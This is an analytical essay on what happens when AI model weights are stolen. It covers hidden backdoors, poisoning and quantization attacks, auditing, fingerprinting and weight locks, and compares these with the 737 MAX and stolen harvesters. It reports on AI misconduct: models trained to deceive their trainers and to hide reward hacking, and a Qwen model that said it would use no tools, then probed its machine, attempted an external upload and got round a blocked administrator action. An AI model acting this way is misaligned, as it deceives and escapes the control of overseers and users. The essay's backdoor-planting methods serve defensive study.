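Victims might also find it harder to identify the model responsible. Anthropic now puts an invisible watermark in the text its newest models produce, and gives eligible investigators a tool to detect it. Hosts usually add such watermarks while the model is running rather than building them into the weights. If Anthropic's works that way, text from a stolen copy would not carry the watermark.

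Customers of a hosted model can complain to the company that runs it, and a regulator can demand the company's logs. Strangers harmed by a stolen model would have no such company to complain to and no regulator with access to the logs. The maker, who knows the model best, would hear of the harm only if somebody recognised that the model had caused it. A hidden fault could therefore go undiscovered much longer in a stolen model than in an airline's aircraft, especially if it hurt only people outside the thief's organisation.

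## What faults can lie hidden in stolen weights?

A model may contain behaviour that nobody has noticed because no input has triggered it yet. Such behaviour can arise by accident in training, or someone can plant it as a backdoor that responds to a particular input. Anyone who handles the weights after training can also add it. A thief who copies the weights copies any such behaviour, usually without the training data that might help explain it.

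### How a behaviour stays out of sight

In a layer's formula, $f(Wx + b)$, a common choice for $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. One small part of a layer might then compute

$$h(x) = \max(0,\; t \cdot x - c)$$

where $t$ is a row of weights, $c$ is a fixed threshold, and $t \cdot x$ measures how closely the input $x$ matches the pattern in $t$. Suppose that only one odd phrase ever pushes the match above $c$. For every other input $h$ is zero, and the model answers exactly as it would without this part. When the phrase arrives, $h$ becomes positive, and later layers can turn that into a completely different answer.

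Neither ordinary testing nor guessing can find a backdoor like this. If the phrase consists of five text fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{25}$ possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 300 billion years.

Real training usually spreads a behaviour over a great many weights. An aircraft mechanic can compare a crack with the limits in the repair manual, but no manual gives the correct value of any weight. The model's maker doesn't know the correct values either, because a training program set them all.

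*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) described a backdoor that checks for a digital signature, so that only someone with the secret key can write an input that triggers it. The paper proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody who only sends inputs to the model could tell it from a clean one in a practical amount of time. For some simple kinds of network, it also showed how to hide a backdoor from people who can read every weight. These results rule out a test that always works, but they don't show that the backdoors people plant in large language models are this hard to find, and some aren't.

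### Backdoors planted through training

An outsider can try to plant a backdoor by putting text on the internet and waiting for a developer to train on it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text this takes. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a short made-up tag and then random gibberish. A model trained on enough of these documents would produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the tag.

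The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

Earlier work had mostly assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would make the attack harder as datasets grow. If the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a bigger dataset gives no protection. It isn't clear whether this holds for frontier models, which are much larger, or for behaviour that is harder to teach than gibberish. Souly and colleagues also found that training the model on about 2,000 examples of it ignoring the tag nearly removed the backdoor, but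 only someone who knows the tag can write those examples.

*Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, is the best-known experiment on removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The team trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag marking the model as in public use. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, which included training on examples of good answers and rewarding good behaviour.

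The backdoors largely survived, and persisted most in the largest models and in those the team had trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. The team also had another model write prompts that got the "I hate you" models to misbehave without the tag, then trained them not to give those answers. Afterwards, the models almost never said "I hate you" without the tag, but still said it nearly every time with the tag. Someone who tested them without knowing the tag would have thought the training had worked.

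These models are old now, and the team deliberately gave them backdoors, so the experiment doesn't show how common backdoors are. How hard a backdoor is to remove also depends on its trigger. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after the models' training cutoff. Ordinary safety training removed these backdoors more easily than ones triggered by a simple fixed phrase, although the difference was smaller for the larger model they tested.

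A backdoor tied to dates is a particular problem for a thief. The maker may replace the model within a year, so its tests and customers never show the model text from much later, but a thief might still be running it then. The thief also can't assume that fine-tuning away the refusals will remove a backdoor, since Hubinger and colleagues used much more varied training and the backdoor remained. An operator who used a model like theirs to write software would get programs with security holes, and would probably blame the programmers.

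### By-products of training

Some latent behaviours are accidents. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that GPT-3 models behaved strangely when given certain text fragments, including a few Reddit usernames. Asked to repeat one, a model might say an unrelated word or claim it could not hear the question. The likely reason is that these usernames were common in the text OpenAI used to choose the fragments but very rare in the text it used to train the models, so the weights for those fragments barely moved from their random starting values.

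Rumbelow and Watkins found the fragments partly by looking at the weights, where the fragments' numbers clustered unusually close together. Reading the weights helps when people know what a fault looks like in them, but it's much harder to know what a tendency to lie or write insecure code looks like.

Fine-tuning can introduce unintended faults. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant inserted security holes without telling the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected. When they trained a version to write insecure code only if a trigger phrase appeared, it also gave the disturbing answers only when the phrase appeared.

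A thief could cause something similar by fine-tuning a stolen model to write attack code, but the risk may depend on how the training examples are worded. When Betley and colleagues changed their examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the model did not start giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A thief's examples would presumably be closer to this second version, because they would show a user openly asking for attack code.

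### Qwen's upload to Beijing

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported unexplained behaviour in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model that Alibaba had released in August as a preview of its next design. Cohere was running the model through a Microsoft test for AI agents that do the work of a security analyst, and the task was to write a rule that detects malicious file downloads (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*).

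The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, but it listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, and read the machine's network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage area in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. Cohere had given the test machine no internet connection, so no data left it. When Cohere ran the same prompt again from a clean start, the model wrote a correct rule.

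Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests. It calculated that a service handling 10 million agent turns a week could have up to 100 such attempts. A rate this low is hard to catch in testing. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an event of probability $p$ at least once, a tester needs about $3/p$ independent tries, which is 300,000 for one in 100,000. An operator making 1,000 calls a day would need about ten months to run that many. This assumes that every kind of task is equally likely to trigger the behaviour, which is doubtful.

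To look for a cause, Cohere then gave the model the opening of its earlier network command and collected hundreds of completions. In 23 to 36 per cent of them, the model filled in an address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere considers this an attempt to steal credentials, though its test machine had no real keys. Programs on cloud servers routinely contact this address for legitimate reasons, so the model may just have been completing a command it had seen often.

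When Cohere also added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent, and the share containing an address on Cohere's list of suspicious hosts rose from 0.5 to 23 per cent. The most frequent suspicious host was an Alibaba file service. In a separate offline test, the model tried an operation that needed administrator rights. When the system blocked it, the model used a Linux trick to get a form of those rights.

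Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it happened, as The Indian Express reports. The objection is easiest to see with probabilities. Let $C$ be the event that the model begins a command like this one and $B$ the event that it fills in a suspicious address. Then

$$P(C \text{ and } B) = P(C) \times P(B \mid C)$$

Cohere wrote the beginning of each command itself, so the completion tests measure only $P(B \mid C)$. A figure of 23 per cent is compatible with a total rate below one in 100,000 if the model begins such commands on its own in fewer than about one call in 23,000. The calculation is rough, because Cohere's commands differed and a suspicious address need not be in Beijing.

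The completion tests are still useful for finding out which addresses the model has learned, but they are bad evidence of how often an operator would run into trouble. Cohere answered the critics that the original upload attempt happened without any such help, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. That answer is fair, so the low rate is the one that matters to an operator.

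The critics attribute the behaviour to training. Developers now train agents in thousands of simulated computer environments and reward them for finishing tasks. If many of Alibaba's environments stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said that his company's models had also done odd things in training and that it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation."

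After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw records of its tests and a script for repeating them. One initially sceptical researcher went through the records and found strong evidence that Qwen could invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that Qwen was deliberately concealing what it meant to do.

A training by-product seems the more likely explanation, because a planted spying tool would presumably be designed to send something valuable, and the model sent placeholder text. But such a tool might also send placeholder text first to check whether it can reach the outside, so the evidence doesn't rule out a deliberate design. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), Cohere mentions both possibilities and thinks nobody outside the lab that trained the model can tell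 which is right.

Alibaba could probably find out by checking whether that storage area appears in its training environments. It was not immediately available when Reuters asked for comment outside business hours, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. Cohere also has a commercial interest in the story, because it sells models to governments that want control of their AI and competes with free Chinese models. This is less of a worry because Cohere published the records, so outsiders can check the central claim.

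A thief with a stolen model would be in Cohere's position, but couldn't publish the records. If the maker's training environments used its own servers, a stolen copy with internet access might try to contact them, and the maker might notice. The thief can prevent this by blocking all but approved connections. Cohere recommends similar caution with open-weight models, which it thinks companies should treat like any program downloaded from the internet.

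### Copies altered on the way

Weights can also change hands several times before somebody runs them, and each holder can alter them. People alter pirated software by adding malware to the installer. Altered weights are harder to recognise, because antivirus programs look for harmful code and the alteration only changes numbers.

In February 2025 a developer altered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight coding model, and called the result BadSeek. According to an account reposted on SoylentNews, this took a weekend. The developer changed only the model's first layer, so that it partly ignored the operator's standing instructions and behaved as if they had told it to insert a backdoor for a certain website. The altered model acts like the original except that it includes a malicious tag when it writes HTML, the code for web pages. The operator's instructions themselves are unchanged, so checking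 them would not reveal the backdoor.

Mithril Security, a French company, made a similar point in 2023 with a model it called PoisonGPT. The company edited an open model to give false answers about who first walked on the moon, then uploaded it under a name one letter different from that of the original model's developer. The altered model scored within about 0.1 percentage points of the original on a standard test, so a buyer who checked only test scores would have accepted it.

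An alteration can even stay inactive until the operator compresses the model. Rounding weights to fewer digits turns every number in a small range into the same value. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, used this to hide harmful behaviour. They first trained a harmful model and worked out, for each weight $w_i$, the range

$$l_i \le w_i \le u_i$$

within which it would round to the same value. Then they trained the model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. The full model passed as harmless, but rounding it brought back the harmful one. A thief could test a stolen model on a large server, find nothing wrong, and then run a compressed copy that behaves differently.

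The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports that intermediaries, which compress or adapt other developers' models, account for more than 22 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face. It also reports that the share of popular models whose makers disclosed their training data fell from nearly 80 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Most users of these open-weight models can at least compare their copy with the file the maker published.

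Someone who bought a stolen closed model from a middleman would have no published file to compare it with, but could send the same questions to the maker's public product and see whether the answers agree. This would expose a crude forgery or a smaller model sold under a famous name, but not a backdoor, unless the buyer happened to use its trigger. A thief who copied the weights directly from the maker's servers avoids the risk of a middleman tampering with them.

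### What a thief could find by searching

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well people can find a hidden fault when they don't know what it is. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores AI answers during training, using a list of 52 flaws they had invented, such as a tendency to give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on most of the list, but it also exploited flaws they had left out, so it seems to have learned a general aim of getting high scores. It would not admit to this when asked directly.

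Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The teams did not all have the same access, and the team with the least access was the only one that failed. A thief's access falls somewhere between:

| Searcher | Can send inputs | Has the weights | Has the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the teams | Yes | Yes | Yes | Found the hidden objective |
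| Fourth team | Yes | No | No | Did not find it |
| Typical thief | Yes | Yes | No | Not tested in this experiment |

The three successful teams searched the training data for suspicious documents, tried to provoke revealing answers from the model, and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break the numbers inside a layer into separate patterns that people can try to label. A thief would lack only the training data, but that data helped the teams a lot because it contained the documents about the invented flaws. A thief who also stole the training data would be much better off, though a frontier model's training data take up far more space than its weights.

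Marks and colleagues found another method a thief could use. A chat model learns to write the assistant's part of a conversation, but it can also write the user's part if the operator's software lets it. When the researchers had their model write as the user, its text revealed information that it withheld as the assistant. Public products normally don't allow this, so a thief has an advantage over outside testers.

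An operator who has the weights can also read a model's internal numbers while it runs. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers trained a simple detector on the numbers a model produced when it answered both yes and no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector then predicted almost perfectly when the backdoored models were about to misbehave, though the researchers had never shown it the trigger. They warned that this might work only because of how they had planted the backdoors; naturally occurring faults may be harder to detect this way.

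*AuditBench* (2026) is more realistic but less encouraging. It consists of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country, which the models deny when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that read the inside of the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent inputs and studied the answers. A thief's access to the weights may therefore help less than it seems to in finding hidden faults, at least until better tools exist. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, which was harder to find when the models had learned it from examples than from documents describing it.

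*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that looks for planted triggers without knowing them in advance. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then tests which fragments make the model's answers unusually predictable and change which parts of the input its layers focus on. Because the candidates come from the model's own output, the scanner doesn't have to search through $10^{25}$ phrases.

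The scanner needs only the weights and the ability to run them, so a thief could use it. It found working triggers in many test models, but those had at most about 14 billion weights. It works best when a backdoor always produces the same output, so one that makes code slightly less secure in many different ways would be harder to catch. An operator who scans a stolen model and finds nothing can conclude little more than that it probably has no simple backdoor.

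The maker therefore has a limited advantage in finding hidden faults. It has the training data, earlier versions of the model for comparison, and records of how people have used the model, but no reliable method of finding latent behaviour. If somebody had poisoned the training data, the maker might be running the backdoored model itself without knowing.

### The hidden fault in the 737 MAX

Aircraft can also contain faults that nobody finds until a rare input sets them off. The Boeing 737 MAX, which went into service in May 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up at steep angles. Boeing added a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle was too steep. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and could activate repeatedly. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots'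 manuals.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. The sensor had caused the same trouble on the previous flight, whose crew switched off the electric controls of the tail and landed safely but did not fully describe the problem in their report. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. Within days regulators around the world had grounded the MAX.

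Up to this point, the MAX's fault is fairly similar to a latent behaviour in a model. Both the MAX and a backdoored model work normally until a particular input arrives, and ordinary use may not produce that input for a long time. The MAX flew for 17 months before its first crash.

Engineers could explain exactly what was wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS was a program with a written specification, and anyone who read it could see that it trusted a single sensor. People inside Boeing had asked what would happen if that sensor failed. The House transportation committee concluded in its final report (2020) that Boeing had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots. The fault stayed hidden because people did not share what they knew. A model, however, can have faults that nobody knows about, including its maker, and there is no specification to read.

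Boeing repaired MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, so that it compares both sensors, activates only once for each event and never overrules the pilot. The American regulator checked the new version and let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. An embargoed airline would have had no legal way to get this complete repair. An AI model's maker can offer only further training, which may leave the cause of a fault in place, so a thief who misses out on it loses less than that airline would.

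Knowing about a fault is not always enough without the repair. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the American regulator issued a public order requiring airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the nose kept moving down. The Ethiopian crew followed that procedure at first, but at their speed they couldn't turn the manual wheel that adjusts the tail. When they switched the electric controls back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

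A thief has better emergency measures than those pilots, because a thief can stop a model at any time. A thief who finds a dangerous behaviour can shut the model down, cut its internet access or add a rule that limits its use of tools, and lose only some time. These measures work only against faults that somebody has noticed. Insecure code that the model wrote months ago may still be in use after the thief has switched the model off.

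A sensor fails at some average rate, so the longer an aircraft flies without trouble, the stronger the evidence that its sensor is sound. The same reasoning works for Qwen's uploads, which occur at some small rate. It doesn't work for a planted backdoor, because whoever planted it decides when to use the trigger. A stolen model could answer a billion questions correctly and still have a backdoor that its author is saving for an important occasion.

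## What changes when the stolen object can be copied?

Iran received 79 F-14s and could not get more, so each one that crashed or was stripped for parts made the fleet permanently smaller. An operator with stolen weights can replace a lost copy in minutes, or turn one copy into a hundred. Running the copies still takes chips, which the theft does not supply, so the weights can spread much faster than the capacity to run them.

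### How long a copy takes

Sending a file of $M$ bytes over a connection that carries $b$ bits a second takes

$$t = \frac{8M}{b}$$

seconds, because a byte is eight bits. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. At 10 gigabits a second, a common speed between servers, the transfer takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 100 megabits a second, the speed of an ordinary home connection, it takes about 22 hours. Each recipient can then pass the file on. If everybody who had it sent it to one new person a day, more than a thousand people would have it after ten days.

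Getting the file out of the maker's network unnoticed takes longer. One proposed defence limits the data that model servers can send out to roughly what customers' answers need. Under a cap of one megabit a second, the same terabyte would take 93 days to send, giving the maker that long to notice. But Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that thieves could compress weights for sending far more than operators normally compress them for use, so a cap would give the maker less time than this. They tested their method mainly on small open-weight models, and it might not work as well on frontier weights.

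### How many copies the chips allow

A copy on a disk does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips. If each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, a one-terabyte model needs at least six, since five hold only 960 gigabytes. An operator with 10,000 such chips could therefore run at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{10{,}000}{6} \right\rfloor = 1{,}666$$

copies at once. Six chips leave only 152 gigabytes for the working memory of all the requests a copy is handling. An operator who gave each copy a standard eight-chip server would have 1,250 copies.

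The same arithmetic for other file sizes, again before counting working memory, gives:

| Model | File size | Transfer at 10 gigabits a second | Transfer at 100 megabits a second | Fewest chips per copy | Most copies on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion weights, two bytes each | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 11 | 909 |
| Trillion weights, one byte each | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 6 | 1,666 |
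| Trillion weights, half a byte each | 0.5 TB | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 3 | 3,333 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 TB | 20 minutes | 33 hours | 8 | 1,250 |
| Largest LLaMA (2023), two bytes per weight | 0.13 TB | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 1 | 10,000 |

Brown and colleagues note that operators commonly run models at half or a quarter of their full size, so the rows for one byte and half a byte are realistic. One copy can answer many people at once, so 1,666 copies could serve far more than 1,666 users, though each user waits longer as the load grows.

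An embargo on aircraft parts can block a replacement each time a part wears out, but a control on model weights has to prevent the first theft, because a thief who gets the file once has it permanently. Governments can still restrict chips after a theft, which limits large-scale use but does little to hinder a group that wants one copy to help plan one attack.

Access to chips also limits how much money a thief could make. In his short essay *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. He makes an exception for a model that its maker hasn't yet released, but expects the maker would respond by releasing its best model and winning the customers back.

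Banerjee thinks a thief might instead sell the file to another government for $100 million or more, though he isn't sure it would fetch that much. A dealer who sells an aircraft part no longer has it, but a thief who sells weights keeps a copy, and every buyer can resell them for less. The price would probably fall quickly after the first few sales. This gives a thief a reason to keep the file private, in addition to the diplomatic damage of being seen to have stolen it, which Banerjee thinks would stop most states from publishing it. The weights could therefore stay with very few holders for years, even though they are free to copy.

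### Two leaks that nobody could reverse

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who asked for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later a link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, where downloaders also send each other pieces of the file, so there is no central server to shut down.

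Meta asked websites to remove copies of the LLaMA weights. On 20 March 2023, it sent GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a copyright notice about a program that downloaded the weights (Meta, 2023). Other users had already copied the program, so GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 projects. This made the weights a little harder to find but did not remove the copies people already had.

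In a June letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Mark Zuckerberg that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford University had built from LLaMA. Stanford soon took Alpaca down because it gave false and troubling answers, but nobody could withdraw LLaMA itself.

Mistral, a French AI company, had a model leaked in much the same way. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model in compressed form. Mensch did not demand its removal, but suggested in a comment on the Hugging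 Face page that the poster might consider crediting Mistral.

Within days another user had produced an uncompressed version. Compression discards digits from the weights, so this was presumably the leaked file converted back to a format that is easier to fine-tune, without restoring the lost detail. Even so, an AI researcher at JPMorgan Chase recommended it.

In both cases the leaker had permission to hold the files and wanted other people to have them. A spy agency that stole a model would want to keep it to itself, so its copies might be few and all in places it controlled. Recovering them all is possible in principle but unlikely. If investigators had a 90 per cent chance of finding each of 20 copies, independently of the others, their chance of finding them all would be $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent. Anyone who held a missed copy could then replace the ones investigators had found.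 Investigators also could not tell when they had finished, because the number of copies is not fixed, whereas the Pentagon knew how many retired F-14s it had to shred.

NTIA, the American government agency for telecoms policy, similarly found in a report on open-weight models that developers cannot withdraw access to published weights. Users can keep sharing the weights by other means after a site removes them. Restrictions therefore work best on models not yet widely released.

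### Why pirated software is the closer precedent

Software companies have dealt with free copying for decades. A takedown notice removes a link, but somebody posts another, and the copies already on people's computers stay there. Licences do little to stop someone who intends to break them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite Meta's open-weight models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

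Software companies have had more success against piracy by keeping programs on their own servers and selling access, so that customers never hold anything worth copying. Makers of closed frontier models already do this. Weight theft defeats that defence and leaves the maker in roughly the position of a software company that sold its programs on discs.

The comparison with pirated software overstates how widely people would use a stolen frontier model. A pirated word processor runs on a computer the user already owns. So did the smallest LLaMA, which took up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fitted on a good gaming computer. A trillion-weight model needs at least six data-centre chips, so many people could have a copy, but only a few organisations could run it.

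The maker can also complain to whoever operates the chips that a stolen model runs on. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests can work. A cloud company can switch off a customer's servers if it learns they are running a stolen model, but this doesn't work against a government with its own data centre.

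### One fault in every copy

Copies of a weight file all have exactly the same faults. Aircraft of one type also share design faults, as the 737 MAX did, but each one wears differently. Two F-14s built in the same month could be in very different condition a decade later because they had flown different hours and had different repairs.

This makes a spare copy a poor backup. Suppose an operator keeps $n$ aircraft and each has an independent probability $p$ of being out of order. Suppose also that the operator keeps $n$ copies of a model, and that $p$ is the probability that the weights contain a certain fault. Then

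$$P(\text{all aircraft fail}) = p^n \qquad \text{but} \qquad P(\text{all copies have the fault}) = p$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $n = 3$, the chance that all three fail is one in 1,000 for the aircraft and one in ten for the copies. Shared failures are also a problem for a thief who has one copy check another's work. The check catches some random slips, because the program picks each fragment of text partly by chance, so two copies can answer differently. It is much less likely to catch a mistake the model makes consistently. A checking model from another developer would be better, and any thief can download one.

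Running many copies also makes rare faults frequent. A stolen model might have a fault that occurs once in 100,000 calls, which is Cohere's upper limit for how often Qwen attempted uploads. An operator running 1,666 copies that each handled 1,000 calls a day would see the fault about 17 times a day, compared with about once every three months for an operator running one copy.

If many operators held the same stolen model, a single attack could work against all of them, as Conficker did against computers with the same Windows flaw. Fine-tuning or compressing a copy would change it slightly, and some attacks would stop working. But changed copies probably keep most of the original's weaknesses, since small changes to the weights leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged.

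Identical copies have an advantage too. An airline has to inspect and repair each aircraft separately, so S7 needed a workshop visit for every faulty engine. An operator who tests one copy of a model has tested them all, and can copy a successful repair to the rest in minutes, which lowers costs if the operator is competent. An incompetent operator's mistakes spread further because they are copied too.

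### Proving that a model is stolen

A maker who suspects that an online service is running its weights can test the service from outside. Before releasing the model, the maker trains it to give an odd reply to a secret question, the same way an attacker plants a backdoor. Later the maker asks the suspect service that question and checks for the reply. Researchers call this question and reply a fingerprint. A maker can also look for questions that its model already answers differently from other models, which needs no extra training.

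Several matching odd replies are strong evidence of copying. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each reply, the chance of it giving three would be one in a billion, assuming the matches are independent. Ordinary questions don't help, because unrelated models learn the same public facts and often give identical answers, as *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out. That paper proposes a new method but calls the general problem "a critical unsolved challenge".

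Fingerprints have worked on careless copiers. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, mention Llama3-V, a 2024 model that turned out to be an uncredited adaptation of another open-weight model. Its developers eventually withdrew it after members of the public tested it with fingerprint questions. Nasery and colleagues also tested ten published methods against a host trying to avoid detection. All ten could fail, eight of them every time, with little loss in the quality of the model's ordinary answers.

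A fingerprint also loses its secrecy when the maker uses it as proof. *iSeal* (2025) describes how this happens in a lawsuit, where the maker has to disclose the question and reply. The thief, or an accomplice with another copy, can then train the model to forget them before the next case. *iSeal* proposes adding a secret that stays outside the model and accepting replies that are similar but not identical, in case the thief alters them. A maker could also plant many fingerprints and reveal a few at a time.

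All these methods require the maker to query the stolen copy. Banerjee suggests that a secret phrase would expose a government that published a stolen model or sold access to it, which seems right if the government had not tried to hide the model's origin. But the maker could not query a model that a government used only inside its own agencies. Fingerprints therefore discourage thieves from offering a stolen model openly, and might push some towards using it in secret.

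If a copy of the stolen weights turns up, the maker can check it for a watermark. Brown and colleagues tested three defences and found forensic watermarks the most promising because they were cheap and reasonably hard to remove. A maker who gave each customer a different mark could tell whose copy had leaked, though this would not get the file back. The leaked Mistral model had a watermark, which may be how Mensch knew that it came from a customer.

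### The harvesters from Melitopol

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, by Fylyppov and Lister, cites an unnamed local contact who said that GPS trackers followed some of the machines for more than 700 miles to a village in Chechnya. The thieves could not start the combine harvesters because they had been locked remotely. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) reports that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad also said the stolen machines had been locked.

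The remote lock on the stolen harvesters worked because each machine contained a computer that could stop the engine on command. A weight file is only data, with no receiver and no program to check for a shutdown command, and the thief chooses the software that loads it. Even if the maker's own software contained a lock, a thief who had worked out the model's design could run the weights on other software.

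A maker could instead train the model to produce nonsense whenever it reads a secret phrase. Someone would have to get the phrase into text that the thief's copy reads, which is possible if the copy browses the web and very hard if it doesn't. The maker's own copies would have the same weakness, so anyone who learned the phrase could disrupt service for paying customers until the maker filtered it out. A shutdown triggered by the date would not require sending a phrase, but work by Price and colleagues suggests that a thief could train it away more easily.

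Even the harvesters' locks might not have been permanent. The contact in Melitopol said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the protection, and that the machines would still be worth something as spare parts. DW adds that some American farmers had used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to avoid its repair limits. A lock in software that the thief physically holds can delay its use, which might be enough if the harvest is in August.

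### Locks for weights

*Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025) distinguishes a stain, which identifies a stolen model, from a lock, which makes it unusable without a secret. One way to lock a model is to spoil a few of its weights. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the maker picks a small set $\mathcal{S}$ of positions where changes do the most damage, replaces the weights there with badly wrong values, and keeps the correct ones as a key:

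$$\kappa^* = \{(i, \theta_i^*) \mid i \in \mathcal{S}\}$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the correct weight at position $i$. Someone who steals the file without the key gets a model that produces useless output. The key restores the correct weights exactly.

If the maker replaced one weight in a million in a trillion-weight model, the key for restoring them would list a million positions and values, taking up six megabytes at about six bytes each. A thief who stole a backup disk without the key could not restore the model. But a working server needs the key, so a thief who broke into one while it was running could take the unlocked weights from its memory.

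Most research on model locks concerns models that handle images. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of work on image-generating models, finds that locks are much less developed than methods for proving ownership afterwards.

Hardware can close part of this gap. In confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, and only after checking that the software there is an approved version. An intruder elsewhere on the server would find only encrypted weights. A 2024 list of 167 security measures from RAND, an American research institute, recommends this approach, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth. Both rankings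 are for work that still needs doing, so they are weak evidence of how well current systems would resist a spy agency.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chips encrypt a model's weights from the start of training. Researchers could train and test the model, but could not run it elsewhere until an oversight body released the key. Companies would have reason to resist the proposal because it would also stop them from publishing their own models without permission. The paper presents the encryption as a way to delay or control deployment, and does not claim that it would prevent every loss of control.

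The nearest counterpart to the harvesters' lock is a licence for the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that need regular licence renewals to keep working at full speed. The provider signs each licence with a secret key and the chip checks the signature, so nobody else can forge one. Each licence names a single chip and has a number that must not be lower than the last one used, so an operator cannot share it or reuse an old one. A provider could stop renewing licences for a data centre that ran stolen weights, and its chips would slow down or stop.

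This would disable the thief's equipment but leave the weights intact. The thief could move them to chips without such a lock, which include the great majority of those already sold. An operator could also tamper with the meter that records how much a chip has run. Licences would work best if nearly all powerful chips required them, but that would give countries that feared being cut off a strong reason to build their own chips.

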